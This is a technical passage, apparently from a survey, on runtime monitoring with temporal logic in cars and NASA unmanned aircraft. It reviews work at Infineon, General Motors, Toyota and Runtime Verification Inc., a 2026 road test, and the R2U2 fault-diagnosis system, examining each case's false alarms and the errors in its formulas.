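Yet both difficulties came from reading the standard. One number that looked like a requirement was an average. In the other case, the standard left something unspecified, and the formula relied on an assumption about physics that did not hold in the model. Someone at Infineon could settle each question, whereas Toyota's designers often had no number to give. A standard seems to help mainly by leaving smaller questions, but someone who knows the design still has to answer them.

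The case is weaker evidence of how well engineers would manage alone, since an inventor of STL took part. Nguyen and Ničković found STL unintuitive for engineers, especially analog designers. Copying rules into formulas is also error-prone. They write that discovery ends one pulse spacing after the last pulse, but their printed formula uses the constant for the pulse's own length, which may be only a misprint. The teaching example in *AMT 2.0* (Ničković, Lebeltel and colleagues, 2018) has a similar slip. The written requirement is that a signal stay low for at least 600 seconds, but the formula asks for 300, so a signal that stayed low for 400 seconds would pass the formula and break the written rule.

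The benefits Nguyen and Ničković list include a common understanding between teams and less manual inspection of waveforms. They write that, for industrial use, AMT still needed graphical templates and a library of ready-made assertions, so that engineers on the next DSI3 project would only have to change the constants. It also needed to explain violations, because engineers still had to trace causes by hand. STL itself might not be enough for DSI3's later phases, in which sensors send coded data.

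The 2018 version of AMT filled some of these gaps. It has named constants, reusable templates with parameters, and an explanation function that picks out a small part of the trace that is enough to prove the violation. In the teaching example, a trigger at time 100 requires the signal to drop below 0.2 volts within 600 seconds and stay there for 300 seconds. The tool marks only three moments when the signal was too high, at 350, 600 and 750. These prove the violation because any 300-second stretch starting between 100 and 700 contains at least one of them.

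This version can measure a trace as well as check it. An engineer describes a pattern, and the tool finds every match and plots the durations as a histogram. Ničković and colleagues illustrate the patterns with the answering pulse from DSI3. If this function had been available in 2014, measuring the spacing would have shown 250 microseconds without anyone having to guess a limit first.

### Monitoring a live sensor and recovering after errors

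AMT needs a stored trace, which becomes impractical once the design runs on real hardware for hours or days. Nguyen and Ničković therefore proposed putting monitors on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. NASA researchers built monitors for unmanned aircraft on the same kind of chip. Jakšić describes an FPGA monitor that he developed with a team including Nguyen and Ničković for another automotive protocol, SENT (Single Edge Nibble Transmission). They published the work in 2017.

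SENT carries readings in one direction, from a sensor to a controller. Carmakers use it in electronic power steering and braking, for example to transmit the angle of the steering wheel. A message, or frame, starts with a synchronization pulse 56 clock ticks long. Eight data pulses follow. Each lasts 12 to 27 ticks, and its length encodes a number from 0 to 15. The frame may end with a pause. The standard allows the voltage at most 6.5 microseconds to fall and 18 microseconds to rise.

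The monitor sampled the signal 70 million times a second and output a verdict for each sample. At two bytes a sample, an hour of recording would take up about 500 gigabytes, more than 2,000 times the size of one DSI3 trace.

A monitor that stops at the first violation is of little use in a test that long. If a pulse breaks a limit in the first minute of a two-day test, the engineers learn nothing from the rest and cannot tell a single glitch from a fault in every frame.

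When a pulse breaks a rule, the team's monitor records the type of error, ignores the signal until it finds a valid synchronization pulse, and resumes checking from that pulse. It also reports each correct frame, so an engineer can compare the number of errors with the number of good frames. Jakšić does not publish such counts from a long test.

After a violation, the monitor misses any further error until the next synchronization pulse. Recovery also needs a recognizable starting signal on the line, so the method works only for protocols that have one. SENT has one, but it isn't unique, because a pause can last from 12 to 127 ticks and a 56-tick pause would match the synchronization pattern.

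The team wrote the rules both in STL and as timed regular expressions, which describe a stretch of signal as a sequence of pieces with limits on their duration. A data pulse is "fall, low, rise, high, lasting 12 to 27 ticks in all", and a frame is a synchronization pulse, eight data pulses and a pause. Timed regular expressions fit a protocol closely, whereas STL needs extra operators to put events in order. The STL rules also passed on a wire stuck at a high voltage, because an if–then rule is satisfied when its condition never occurs. The team therefore replaced "if the edge occurs, its timing is right" with "the edge occurs and its timing is right", so that the monitor signals each correct edge and a stuck wire produces no signals.

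To check a whole frame, the STL monitor used 4,322 lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic units) and the regular-expression monitor used 350. Part of the difference arose because the team wrote the regular-expression circuit directly in a hardware language, while a general-purpose translator generated the STL circuit.

In the laboratory, a sensor's signal passed through a digital model of the car's wiring before it reached the monitors. When the team raised the simulated wire's capacitance, the signal's edges became too slow and the monitor reported a violation. The team caused the violation on purpose and nothing acted on the alarm, but unlike in the DSI3 trial, the monitor was checking a real sensor live.

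Jakšić also built monitors that give recordings from an Infineon sensor a graded score. Unlike ordinary robustness, this score adds up all the changes needed to repair the signal. For the rise-time rule, the circuit that measured the distance from satisfying the rule needed 136,321 lookup tables, and the one that measured the distance from breaking it needed 405,604. The yes-or-no monitor for rise time in the frame checker needed 113.

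## Driver assistance at General Motors and Toyota: cruise control and braking

Infineon's engineers could check their chip against a published standard, but many driver-assistance features have no comparable standard. One example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car for traffic ahead. Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman had no written specification when they tested a General Motors prototype of such a feature. *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing* (2014) describes the work, a collaboration between General Motors and Carnegie Mellon University.

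### A monitor on the car's network

The team had limited access to source code and added no monitoring code to the feature. Their monitor was external and read only messages that the control units already sent each other. Control units in most cars share a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, which carries each unit's messages to all the others. A device that only reads from the bus cannot delay the feature or change what it does. But it receives only the data that the units broadcast, at the rate they broadcast it.

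In place of a specification, Kane and colleagues asked engineers how the feature ought to behave. The answers became seven rules, numbered 0 to 6, in a simplified language based on MTL. One rule concerned headway, the time the car would need to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead. If headway falls below 1.0 second, it must recover within 5 seconds:

always (headway < 1.0 → eventually[0,5] (headway ≥ 1.0))

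At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), a headway of 1.0 second is a gap of 30 meters. If another driver cuts in 21 meters ahead at the same speed, the headway is 0.7 seconds. Braking steadily at about 0.5 m/s² brings it back to 1.0 second by the end of the 5 seconds, because the gap grows while the car's own speed falls. If the other car is 5 meters per second slower, the cruise control has to brake at about 1.9 m/s² to meet the same limit. How hard the rule is to satisfy therefore depends partly on the other driver.

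The rule also allows some behavior that an engineer might dislike. It requires only that headway reach 1.0 second at some moment in every 5-second window, so a car that follows at 0.6 seconds and briefly drops back to 1.0 second every 4 seconds never violates it.

### Thirty-two runs with injected faults

Kane and colleagues started on a hardware-in-the-loop bench. In ordinary simulated driving, a good feature rarely violates the rules, so a monitor that reports no violations could be working correctly or faulty. They therefore used fault injection, deliberately feeding the system abnormal inputs. Over 32 runs, the feature violated every rule except Rule 0 at least once.

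These violations show that the monitor could detect six kinds of bad behavior and that the prototype did not fully guard against bad inputs. They don't show how often the feature would receive such inputs in a real car, which depends on how often sensors and networks fail in that way. The thirty-two runs without a violation of Rule 0 could mean that the feature always obeyed the rule, or that none of the injected faults tested it.

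### False alarms in the road logs

The team then checked a couple of hours of logs from a real prototype vehicle. Only Rules 2, 3 and 4 fired. Kane and colleagues judged every violation to be a sign of an overly strict rule, so all of them count as false alarms. The causes were partly on the road and partly in the data:

- Hills change a car's speed without any decision by the cruise control. A feature that asks for more engine force at the foot of a climb may be doing its job, although the same request on a flat road would look wrong.
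- Cut-ins shorten the gap in an instant. The feature needs time to respond, and a rule that expects an immediate response fires before it can.
- Some messages arrive more slowly than the monitor's steps, so the monitor reads the same value several times. If a message arrives every 40 milliseconds and the monitor steps every 10, a steadily falling value appears to stand still at three steps out of four. A rule that requires the value to be falling fails at each of those three.
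- The range to the target, which is the vehicle ahead, jumps from zero when the sensor picks up a new vehicle. If the range goes from 0 to 60 meters in one 10-millisecond step, a rule about its rate of change sees a car receding at 6,000 meters per second.

The last two causes have technical remedies. The monitor can compare a value with the last new message instead of the last step, and it can wait for a few readings after a vehicle appears before applying rules about change. Kane and colleagues list this "warm-up" after a sudden change of mode among the open problems. A longer warm-up removes more false alarms, but it also keeps the rule off just after a cut-in, when the risk of a collision may be highest.

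Hills and cut-ins are harder to handle because they require a better rule. An engineer could add an exception for slopes, but only if the car broadcasts the slope or the monitor can estimate it.

The test was also short, at a couple of hours. If genuine faults occurred at random times, two hours without one would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 1.5 faults an hour. The logs are therefore only weak evidence that the feature was sound, though they are good evidence that the rules were too strict for ordinary driving.

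### Guessing what the feature intends

Many of the engineers' expectations were about intent, for example that the cruise control should not try to speed up when the car is already too close to the one ahead. The network messages don't include the feature's intent, so a monitor has to infer it from outputs, such as a rise in the engine force the feature requests. That rise might be an attempt to accelerate, a correction for a slope, or a tiny fluctuation in a control loop that is slowing the car overall.

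Kane and colleagues call this approximation of intent from limited information one of the main remaining problems. An engineer can loosen the approximation, for instance by ignoring increases that are small or last less than half a second, but each allowance also hides some real faults. A threshold for small increases misses a slow, persistent rise made of equally small steps, and the half-second allowance misses a fault that lasts 0.4 seconds. If the headway limit were 10 seconds instead of 5, a feature that tailgated for 9 seconds would pass.

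The logs can show how many alarms a change removes, but not how many faults it would miss, because they contained no confirmed fault. To find that out, an engineer could recheck the fault-injection runs with the relaxed rules and see which violations disappear. A later section describes a similar tuning problem that test engineers faced on rail vehicles.

In the bench tests, the rules detected misbehavior that the experimenters had provoked, but the road tests exposed only defects in the rules themselves. Bench tests alone would have given little warning of how the rules would perform in traffic.

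### EgMon and the replay of network logs

The 2014 work used the monitor mainly as a test oracle. Kane and others at Carnegie Mellon later built EgMon, an online monitor for an autonomous research vehicle. Such vehicles contain many ready-made components whose code the monitor's designers cannot read or change, so EgMon also only reads messages from the network. It converts these messages into true-or-false statements and checks them against MTL rules whose time windows all have a fixed end.

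EgMon checks eagerly, meaning it looks for a violation before a rule's whole time window has passed. If a car must stay below a speed limit for 10 seconds and exceeds it after 2, an eager monitor can raise the alarm 8 seconds earlier than one that relies on pastification. Eager checking doesn't help with the headway rule, which can fail only when its 5 seconds are over.

EgMon detected violations of several safety requirements when its designers ran it on logs from tests of the vehicle. This is a better result than the cruise control logs gave, but it came from recorded tests of a research vehicle. Kane went further in a doctoral thesis, *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), by replaying logs from a network bus in real time to a monitor on an embedded computer. The monitor could keep up with the messages, but because the signals were recorded, an alarm could not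 have changed what the machine did.

The thesis also addresses two problems from the General Motors trial. It includes specification patterns for turning informal rules into formulas, much like Toyota's signal templates, and a pattern for a safety case, the structured argument engineers present to show that a system is safe enough. The safety case argues that adding the monitor does not endanger the system it monitors, which is much easier to show if the monitor can only read the bus and not send messages.

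### RV-ECU: a monitor that blocks messages

*RV-ECU* (Daian, Manja and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype monitor that can intervene. It came from Runtime Verification Inc., which worked with the Toyota InfoTechnology Center in the United States and the supplier DENSO. The monitor can run as a "global" monitor on its own electronic control unit (ECU), where it reads all the traffic on the bus, or as a "local" monitor inside an existing ECU, where it can stop that unit from sending an unsafe message.

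Their example is a minivan whose rear sliding doors open in response to messages on the bus. The motor may open a door only if the driver has unlocked the doors and nobody has locked them since. In linear temporal logic, which has no time limits, the rule is roughly:

always (door opens → (no lock since the last unlock))

When the rule fails, a recovery action closes the door. Daian and colleagues give three ways the rule could fail. A hacker could gain control of the entertainment system and send a false "open" message, a faulty control unit could send one by mistake, or a passenger could press the button while the car is moving. In most cars the door's own control unit checks for the passenger's mistake but, they argue, not for the other two. A global monitor treats all three the same way because it checks the message, not where it came from.

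The team connected a development board to the body network of a 2012 Honda Odyssey through the control unit for the driver's door lock. They planned to demonstrate the door rule on the van at a conference, but they report no count of violations or false alarms. The trial therefore shows that the hardware can be attached to a production car, but it shows little about how the rule performs in daily use.

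Daian and colleagues put more effort into the correctness of the monitor. A compiler turns the rule into code and is meant to also produce a mathematical proof that the code implements the rule, which independent software can check. This removes one source of error, but it would not have prevented any of the false alarms in the General Motors logs, which all came from a rule or its data.

Such errors matter more when a monitor can act. An over-strict rule in a log wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas in RV-ECU it could suppress a legitimate command. The door rule could fail at start-up. If the monitor restarts when the doors are already unlocked, it has no record of an unlock message and could prevent a passenger from getting out. Another proposed rule would forbid a shift into neutral above a certain speed unless the driver is braking. Daian and colleagues suggest it as a defense against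 the attack that two security researchers demonstrated on a Jeep Cherokee, which led to a recall of 1.4 million cars. However, a driver whose accelerator has stuck may want to shift into neutral, and may try to do so before braking.

The paper acknowledges that a monitor could wrongly override a controller. It argues that ordinary control code could just as easily contain the same mistaken assumption, and that conventional testing should reveal the mistake in either place. That seems fair for rules that engineers already follow informally, but less so for a new rule that nobody has tried on the road.

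Daian and colleagues also note that passing safety-critical messages through a monitor could as much as double that traffic on an already crowded bus. The prototype did not support real-time limits, so it could not have expressed the 5-second headway rule. The company couldn't design such support without knowing what carmakers needed, and the carmakers' specifications were proprietary. Daian and colleagues saw the industry's lack of rigorous specifications as the main risk to adoption, a problem Kane and colleagues had also met at General Motors.

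The company was looking for a carmaker or supplier willing to try the technology. A grant abstract from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes a small-business project to commercialize runtime verification for embedded systems, and gives car hacks and recalls as examples. Neither document names a carmaker that adopted the product.

### Toyota: two safety features that conflict

Toyota's InfoTechnology Center also ran its own study, this time with STL. Manufacturers can now add software to cars after sale, and a new feature might interfere with an old one in a way that neither design team foresaw. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (Watanabe, Kang and colleagues, 2018) uses two simulated features to show how a monitor could detect this interference.

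The existing feature reduces the damage in pile-ups. When a car is about to hit another from behind at a junction, it sends its estimated time to collision to the standing car by radio. The feature then applies the standing car's brakes so that the impact doesn't push it into the junction. The driver must still be able to escape, so the feature withdraws its braking request if the driver presses the gas pedal.

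The newly downloaded feature prevents false starts. If the driver of a stationary or slowly rolling car presses the gas pedal abruptly, the feature treats the press as accidental and requests minimal torque from the engine controller. It identifies accidental presses from the car's speed and how far and fast the pedal moves.

Watanabe and colleagues specified each feature with a contract, which states separately what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. For the pile-up feature, the surroundings include the pedals and the engine and brake controllers.

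| Formula | Condition | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle requirement 1 | The car is stationary and a collision from behind is imminent | Brakes on and engine at minimum until the collision |
| Vehicle requirement 2 | The car is slow, the driver presses the gas pedal, and no collision has happened yet | Within a set time, brakes off and engine torque matching the pedal |
| Pile-up feature's guarantee | As in requirement 2, with the brake pedal released | Within a set time, the feature requests zero braking |
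| Pile-up feature's assumption | The car is slow and nothing requests braking | Within a set time, brakes off and engine torque matching the pedal |
| False-start feature's guarantee | The car is slow and the gas pedal moves abruptly | The feature requests minimal engine torque until the driver releases the pedal |

The pile-up feature can only send requests, so it can't meet requirement 2 alone. Its guarantee is that it withdraws the brake request, and its assumption is that the controllers then release the brakes and let the engine respond to the pedal.

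The false-start feature broke that assumption. In the simulated scenario, a car approaches from behind too fast to stop, and a scripted driver presses the gas pedal all the way down to get away, which raises the driver's engine request to the maximum. The false-start feature detects the abrupt press while the car is stationary and reduces the request to 20 percent or less. The car fails to accelerate, although the pile-up feature has stopped braking as required. The robustness of the pile-up feature's assumption then fell below zero, and the monitor reported a violation. With the false-start feature switched off, the same monitor reported no violation.

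Each feature had worked as its designers intended, so a test of either one alone could have passed. The two conflicted when combined, and the monitor could detect this because the contract stated what the pile-up feature needed from the rest of the car. Watanabe and colleagues had chosen the features to illustrate such a conflict, so the monitor confirmed a problem they had built in. A smaller, unplanned finding was that the monitor also reported violations of the pile-up feature's own guarantee, which the researchers traced to errors in their Simulink model of the feature.

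### What the formulas leave out

Watanabe and colleagues describe their published formulas as a partial list, but even these show how easily a contract can differ from what its writers meant. Under the paper's definition of "until", requirement 1 holds only if the collision happens, so it fails even when the approaching driver stops in time. Requirement 1 also makes no exception for the gas pedal, so a driver who accelerates to escape with the brakes released violates it, even though this satisfies requirement 2.

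The guarantee of the false-start feature has the same form. It holds only if the driver releases the pedal within a set time, so a monitor for it partly checks the driver. The feature could limit the engine correctly throughout and still fail its guarantee because the driver kept pressing. In the simulation, the guarantee was not satisfied until the driver released the pedal, around 8 seconds into the run.

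Watanabe and colleagues state that the pile-up feature's guarantee and assumption together ensure requirement 2. But the guarantee applies only when the brake pedal is released, and requirement 2 has no such condition. When both pedals are pressed, requirement 2 still calls for acceleration, which the printed guarantee doesn't ensure. Another contract may cover this case.

A real car would also need tolerances, because the assumption requires engine torque to equal the value that corresponds to the pedal angle. The robustness of an exact equality is zero at best and negative whenever the two values differ, so ordinary sensor noise would keep the rule permanently in violation.

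### What should happen after the alarm

Watanabe and colleagues propose leaving the monitor in the car after sale. If a downloaded feature violates an assumption of an existing one, the monitor could disable the new feature and notify the manufacturer, which would issue a software update. They did not build this, and they list how to respond safely to violations as an open problem.

Disabling the false-start feature would help the driver in the scenario, but it would remove the protection from a driver who has hit the wrong pedal. The feature has to infer from the pedal's movement whether the driver meant to press it, as the General Motors monitor had to infer the cruise control's intended action from its requests. A driver trying to escape in a panic can produce the same pedal signal as one who panics and presses the wrong pedal. The warning of an approaching car would help to distinguish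 the two, but only if one feature could use the other's information, which requires changing the design rather than the monitor.

### The cost in computing time and training

Watanabe and colleagues generated the monitors with Breach, a tool that Toyota's engine researchers also used for requirement mining. They chose it because it produces online monitors as Simulink blocks, which fitted their existing models. They simulated the vehicle physics in Unity, a video game development environment.

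To simulate a 30-second scenario, Simulink needed 1.871 seconds of processor time with the monitor and 0.420 seconds without it, about 4.5 times as much. The ratio is large mainly because the simulation itself took so little computing. The monitor added 1.45 seconds, or about 5 percent of real time on the machine used. In Toyota's far slower diesel simulations, monitoring added less than 1 percent. Neither figure is a guide to the load on a car's own control unit, which is usually much slower than a desktop computer. Watanabe and colleagues expected a production version to need a dedicated control unit or other hardware, and called for more efficient monitoring code.

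They also tested the messaging software that connected the simulated components. With 200 devices on a local network, it delivered about 5,220 messages a second, with an average delay of 0.5 seconds. They considered this adequate for emulating a car's network in tests. Half a second is a long delay for a feature that reacts to an imminent collision, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters in that time. They left open whether the same arrangement would work inside a vehicle.

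One member of the team, an automotive engineer who had designed controllers but had no experience with formal specification, needed about 1.5 months to study STL and become comfortable with it. This is one of the few published figures for how long such training takes, but it covers only one person, and the paper doesn't report how many hours a week the training took or how the researchers judged that the engineer was comfortable. The errors in the printed formulas suggest that people who are comfortable with the notation can still write formulas that don't mean what they intend.

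Watanabe and colleagues considered the effort worthwhile but wanted tools to reduce it. They asked for a collection of common automotive patterns, much as Toyota's engine group and Nguyen and Ničković had. They also wanted software to help divide a whole-vehicle requirement into contracts for the vehicle's parts, and a way to start with a simple design in linear temporal logic and later check that the detailed STL version agrees with it. Finally, they asked for easy installation, tutorials and good documentation.

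### Monitors on public roads in 2025 and 2026

No carmaker or supplier appears to have published an account in 2025 or 2026 of running STL or MTL monitors on road vehicles. The closest work from a carmaker is Toyota's RTAMT library, which Yamaguchi and colleagues tried on the simulated home robot and on a Simulink model of an aircraft's elevator controls.

The most detailed recent road test was of a Baylor University monitor, which Quansah and Bonnah (2026) describe in *SENTIL*. The monitor can also check rules about probability, such as "the chance of keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds is at least 99 percent". Before monitoring begins, the program compares past sensor readings with the true values to learn what errors the sensor makes. For each new reading, it generates many versions of the signal that the sensor's error would allow, checks the formula on each, and reports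 the share that satisfy it. This addresses sensor error more directly than a single verdict does, but it needs a lot of computing. By the statistical bound the paper uses, estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 versions.

They installed the monitor on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, in the trunk of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle drove 87 kilometers in 120 minutes on public roads, in city and highway traffic. The monitor checked 60 formulas 85 times a second, which left 11.76 milliseconds for each round. The average round took 9.57 milliseconds and the slowest 11.09, so the monitor met every deadline. At about 0.16 milliseconds per formula, the slowest round left time for roughly four more formulas.

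Quansah and Bonnah write that RTAMT would need 47 milliseconds for equivalent rules and would exceed the deadline "by a factor of 47". The correct factor is about four, so RTAMT would still be too slow.

The monitor reported 23 violations, or one about every five minutes. In three of them, the probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level as the vehicle merged into dense traffic. Quansah and Bonnah call the violations actionable information, but they don't say how many were false alarms or whether an engineer changed anything as a result. The General Motors experience suggests that merging would cause false alarms, because other drivers close gaps suddenly. A real loss of safety is also most likely during merging, so the three cases can't be classified without looking at the recordings.

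The road test's report describes the amount of testing more clearly than the General Motors one, giving the hours, distance and number of rules. Kane and colleagues' shorter account is more useful to someone writing rules, because they inspected their violations and explained the causes. Quansah and Bonnah's figures show that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to checking dozens of formulas in a moving car. Their vehicle used cameras and laser scanning to list the objects around it. Errors in such a list can mislead a monitor that relies on it, a problem that a later section discusses for monitors of learned driving functions.

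## NASA unmanned aircraft: onboard health management with R2U2

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) does part of the fault diagnosis for a small unmanned aircraft during flight. In the car trials, an engineer studied the recording after a rule failed and decided whether the feature, a sensor or the rule itself was to blame. A small unmanned aircraft often can't wait for that, because it may be out of radio range, often has no spare sensors, and has nobody on board to compare a suspicious altitude with the view outside. R2U2 combines MTL monitors with a statistical model that ranks the likely faults. The work began in 2013 at NASA's Ames Research Center, and *Temporal-Logic Based Runtime Observer Pairs for System Health Management of Real-Time Systems* (Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann, 2014) sets out the core of the design.

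R2U2 has to be unobtrusive, so it runs on its own chip, an FPGA. Engineers can't add monitoring code to the autopilots of commercial aircraft, because certification rules forbid it or because the autopilot code is closed, export-controlled or classified (Rozier 2017, *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools*). In *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, Schumann, Rozier and colleagues suggest connecting R2U2 to the flight computer by a serial cable with two wires, one for receiving data and one for electrical ground, so that, like Kane's monitor at General Motors, it can read data but not send it.

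On the chip, a first stage filters the signals and turns them into true-or-false statements such as "altitude is at least 600 feet". The temporal monitors check these statements, and a last stage weighs the verdicts. As usual in MTL, the formulas don't contain the thresholds. The verdicts also have no robustness value, so they don't show how far a signal was from its threshold. To change a rule, an engineer loads a new binary file. Earlier hardware monitors needed a new circuit design for each change, which can take the design software tens of minutes to hours to produce.

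### Two observers for one battery rule

One of the rules for NASA's Swift, an electric research aircraft with a 13-meter wingspan, protects the battery from overheating. The aircraft must not draw more than 50 amperes for more than 30 seconds in a row. Schumann and colleagues write this part of the rule as:

always ((current > 50) until[0,29] (current ≤ 50))

The left side of "until" is redundant, because the current is above 50 whenever it is not at or below 50. The rule therefore requires that, from any second, the current be at or below 50 at some point within the next 29 seconds.

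R2U2 builds two observers for every formula about the future. Each second, the synchronous observer outputs true, false or "maybe" for that second. The asynchronous observer outputs nothing until the readings determine whether the formula is true or false, which happens by the time the window closes. It then outputs the verdict and the seconds it applies to. The table traces the part inside "always" through two invented overloads, with one reading per second.

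| Second | Current (amperes) | Synchronous observer | Asynchronous observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | True | True for second 9 |
| 10 to 29 | 60 | Maybe | Nothing yet |
| 30 | 45 | True | True for seconds 10 to 30 |
| 31 to 59 | 60 | Maybe | Nothing yet |
| 60 | 60 | Maybe | False for second 31 |
| 61 | 60 | Maybe | False for second 32 |
| 62 | 45 | True | True for seconds 33 to 62 |

The first overload lasts 20 seconds and does no harm. The second breaks the rule, and the alarm comes at second 60, 29 seconds after the overload began. The synchronous observer never outputs "false" for this rule because a single high reading can't break it. Its "maybe" would be useless as an alarm because it also appears during harmless overloads. Rozier and Schumann's overview of the tool, *R2U2* (2017), gives other reasons for having this observer. Its steady output shows that the monitor is still running,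 and other onboard systems that work to a fixed clock can read a value at every step.

Other rules are slow because their "if" part takes a long time to confirm. For example, one rule requires the aircraft to start climbing within 2 seconds of pitching up if it holds its nose up for 20 seconds. If the aircraft pitches up and doesn't climb, the monitor can't report a violation until the nose has stayed up for the full 20 seconds. The long condition keeps brief movements from causing false alarms, but it delays the alarm until 18 seconds after the deadline.

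### How a Bayesian network ranks the faults

A violation shows that something is wrong but often doesn't identify the cause. If the indicated airspeed falls below the aircraft's stall speed, the cause could be a broken airspeed sensor, a dangerous maneuver or a dead engine. R2U2 passes the verdicts to a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to their symptoms with probabilities and uses the observed symptoms to compute how likely each cause is.

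The network for the Swift's altimeters is small enough to work through. The barometric altimeter measures height above sea level and the laser altimeter measures height above the ground. The network uses only the trend of each, rising or falling, together with the direction of vertical speed from the inertial unit, which senses motion and is noisy. Before any evidence, the barometer has a 90 percent chance of being healthy and the laser 70 percent. A healthy altimeter always shows the true trend, and a broken one is right half the time. The inertial unit shows the true direction 70 percent of the time, the wrong one 10 percent, and is otherwise unclear. With these published numbers, the results come out as follows:

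| Barometer | Laser | Inertial unit | Chance barometer is healthy | Chance laser is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rising | 95% | 82% |
| Rising | Falling | Rising | 91% | 3% |
| Rising | Falling | Unclear | 73% | 19% |
| Falling | Falling | Rising | 89% | 77% |

In the second row, only the laser altimeter shows a descent, so the network attributes the disagreement to a laser fault. In the last row, both altimeters show a descent, and the network attributes the disagreement to the noisy inertial unit. The network can distinguish a bad sensor from a real hazard because a real descent shows up in several instruments, whereas a fault usually affects one. This method fails if two instruments go wrong in the same direction. If both altimeters were broken and showed a descent, their readings would match the last row, and the network would rate them as probably healthy.

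The third row shows how much the diagnosis depends on the weakest instrument. Without the inertial unit's direction, the barometer's rating drops from 91 to 73 percent, and the network attributes the fault to the laser mainly because the designers had assumed that lasers fail more often.

### The fault that grounded the Swift

Reinbacher and colleagues tried the altimeter network on data from a Swift flight in which the laser altimeter failed. In another case, a problem during a series of flight tests disrupted the Swift's data transmissions to the ground, and the aircraft stayed grounded for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause. The cause was a mismatch in the configuration of the magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. Internal buffers overflowed, and the sensor's link delivered more and more corrupted data packets.

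The R2U2 team later fed the recorded data to the monitor, which used six formulas to distinguish five possible faults. Rozier and Schumann print four of the formulas:

- The magnetometer sends between 63 and 66 packets a second.
- Bad packets are rare.
- The rate of bad packets does not appear to increase.
- When the aircraft turns, the magnetometer's readings change too, with only occasional exceptions.

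R2U2 diagnosed the problem at the speed of the original flight, and Rozier and Schumann conclude that it could have avoided the delay. They don't report how many seconds the diagnosis took, but the longest of the four formulas looks 200 seconds ahead, so the verdicts would have taken minutes at most.

R2U2 was right about a real fault in real data. But the team developed these formulas with the grounding as its main example, so the replay doesn't show that anyone would have thought of the right formulas beforehand. The argument that someone would have rests on the list of possible faults, which came from the sensor's manual.

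The network could not distinguish a fault in the sensor itself from a receiver underrun, in which the flight computer's receiver runs out of data. When the team simulated the failures one by one, these two gave the same result. Rozier and Schumann resolve this by building into the network the assumption that sensor faults are more common. That is a sensible way to choose where to look first, but it means that whenever a receiver underrun occurs, the network's diagnosis will be a sensor fault.

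### Simulated attacks on the DragonEye

The next experiments, in the paper *R2U2* (Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann, 2017), involved deliberate attacks on the NASA DragonEye, a drone with a 1.1-meter wingspan and open-source flight software. The paper's introduction mentions case studies on a real DragonEye, but most of the experiments ran in simulation or on a bench with the drone's flight computer, and the team injected all the attacks itself.

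The connection was also more intrusive than the two-wire cable. The team added a flight software task that collected internal values and sent them to R2U2 five times a second. They gave it the lowest priority so that it would not delay the drone's normal work. Even this change could require certified software to be recertified, and Moosbrugger and colleagues describe tapping the electrical signals as the way to avoid that.

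| Simulated attack | Signs the monitor combined | Hours on formulas and model | Hours on set-up and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful control settings sent in flight | A settings command and a lasting oscillation | 10 | 30 |
| Hijack by a second ground station | Bad packets, unusual requests, a flood of navigation commands | 10 | 25 |
| False GPS signals | A growing gap between the GPS position and the inertial estimate | 10 | 45 |

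In 2000 the pilot of a Predator drone mistakenly sent a command that erased the aircraft's settings and radio frequencies, and the $3.7 million aircraft crashed. The first attack in the experiment resembled this accident. The attacker changed a control setting so that the drone's nose swung up and down. Operators also change settings, and turbulence can shake an aircraft, so the rule looked for both a settings command and an oscillation of at least 60 seconds within 400 seconds. R2U2 flagged this attack and a second one that caused a faster oscillation.

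The printed formula requires both events, but not in any particular order. If turbulence shook the drone for a minute and the operator then adjusted a setting to calm it, the formula would report an attack. For the faster oscillation, the team shortened the time window to 100 seconds to reduce false alarms, which makes this case rarer but still possible.

In the hijack experiment, the attacker first sent many malformed packets while trying to connect. The estimated probability of an attack rose from 3 to 8 percent, but the network rated a poor radio link as the more likely cause. About 86 seconds later the attacker began requesting information about the aircraft, and the probability of an attack rose to 63 percent and soon to 98 percent. The estimate of the link's health recovered at the same time, because an attack now explained the bad packets better than a faulty radio did.

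Then the probability fell to 40 percent while the attack was still in progress. The rule for bad packets covered only the last 100 seconds, and the first bad packets were now older than that. About 24 seconds later the attacker flooded the link with navigation commands, and the probability rose to 95 percent. An autopilot that reacted to anything above 50 percent would have stopped reacting just before the attacker took control. A longer period would avoid this, but it would also connect more unrelated events.

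R2U2 only detected the attack, so the drone could not have defended itself. In the simulation, the attacker's commands immediately overrode every correction the operator made, and the only way to stop the hijack was to crash the drone on purpose.

In the third experiment, a bench test, the attacker gradually shifted the GPS signal so that the drone veered away while its own data showed a straight course. The network gave a high probability of spoofing throughout the attack. Moosbrugger and colleagues caution that mountains or tall buildings can weaken GPS reception and produce a similar gap between the two position estimates.

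The team did not measure false positives or negatives, leaving that to future work. They tried to provoke false warnings with harmless events that resembled attacks, adjusted the models by trial and error, and presented one demonstration flight per attack. They took the probabilities in the networks mainly from "educated guesses". The detections therefore show that the formulas and networks can describe these attacks, but not how often the monitor would raise an alarm in ordinary flying.

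### Chip space

R2U2 had enough computing resources on a board the size of a credit card, whose FPGA has 53,200 lookup tables. The temporal monitors and one unit for the Bayesian calculations used 10,009 of them, or 19 percent, and ten such units used 41 percent. These figures don't grow with the number of formulas, because the chip holds a general processor for formulas, whereas Jakšić's sensor monitors had a separate circuit for each one.

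Threshold tests, such as "altitude is at least 600 feet", used more hardware than any other step, although they look simple. Moving the tests for 128 inputs from software onto the FPGA increased the design to 45,046 lookup tables, or 85 percent of those on the chip. In the experiments, software on the same board ran the tests instead. The serial link also limits the number of signals, since it could carry about 2,000 bytes per reading at five readings a second.

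### Errors in the example rules

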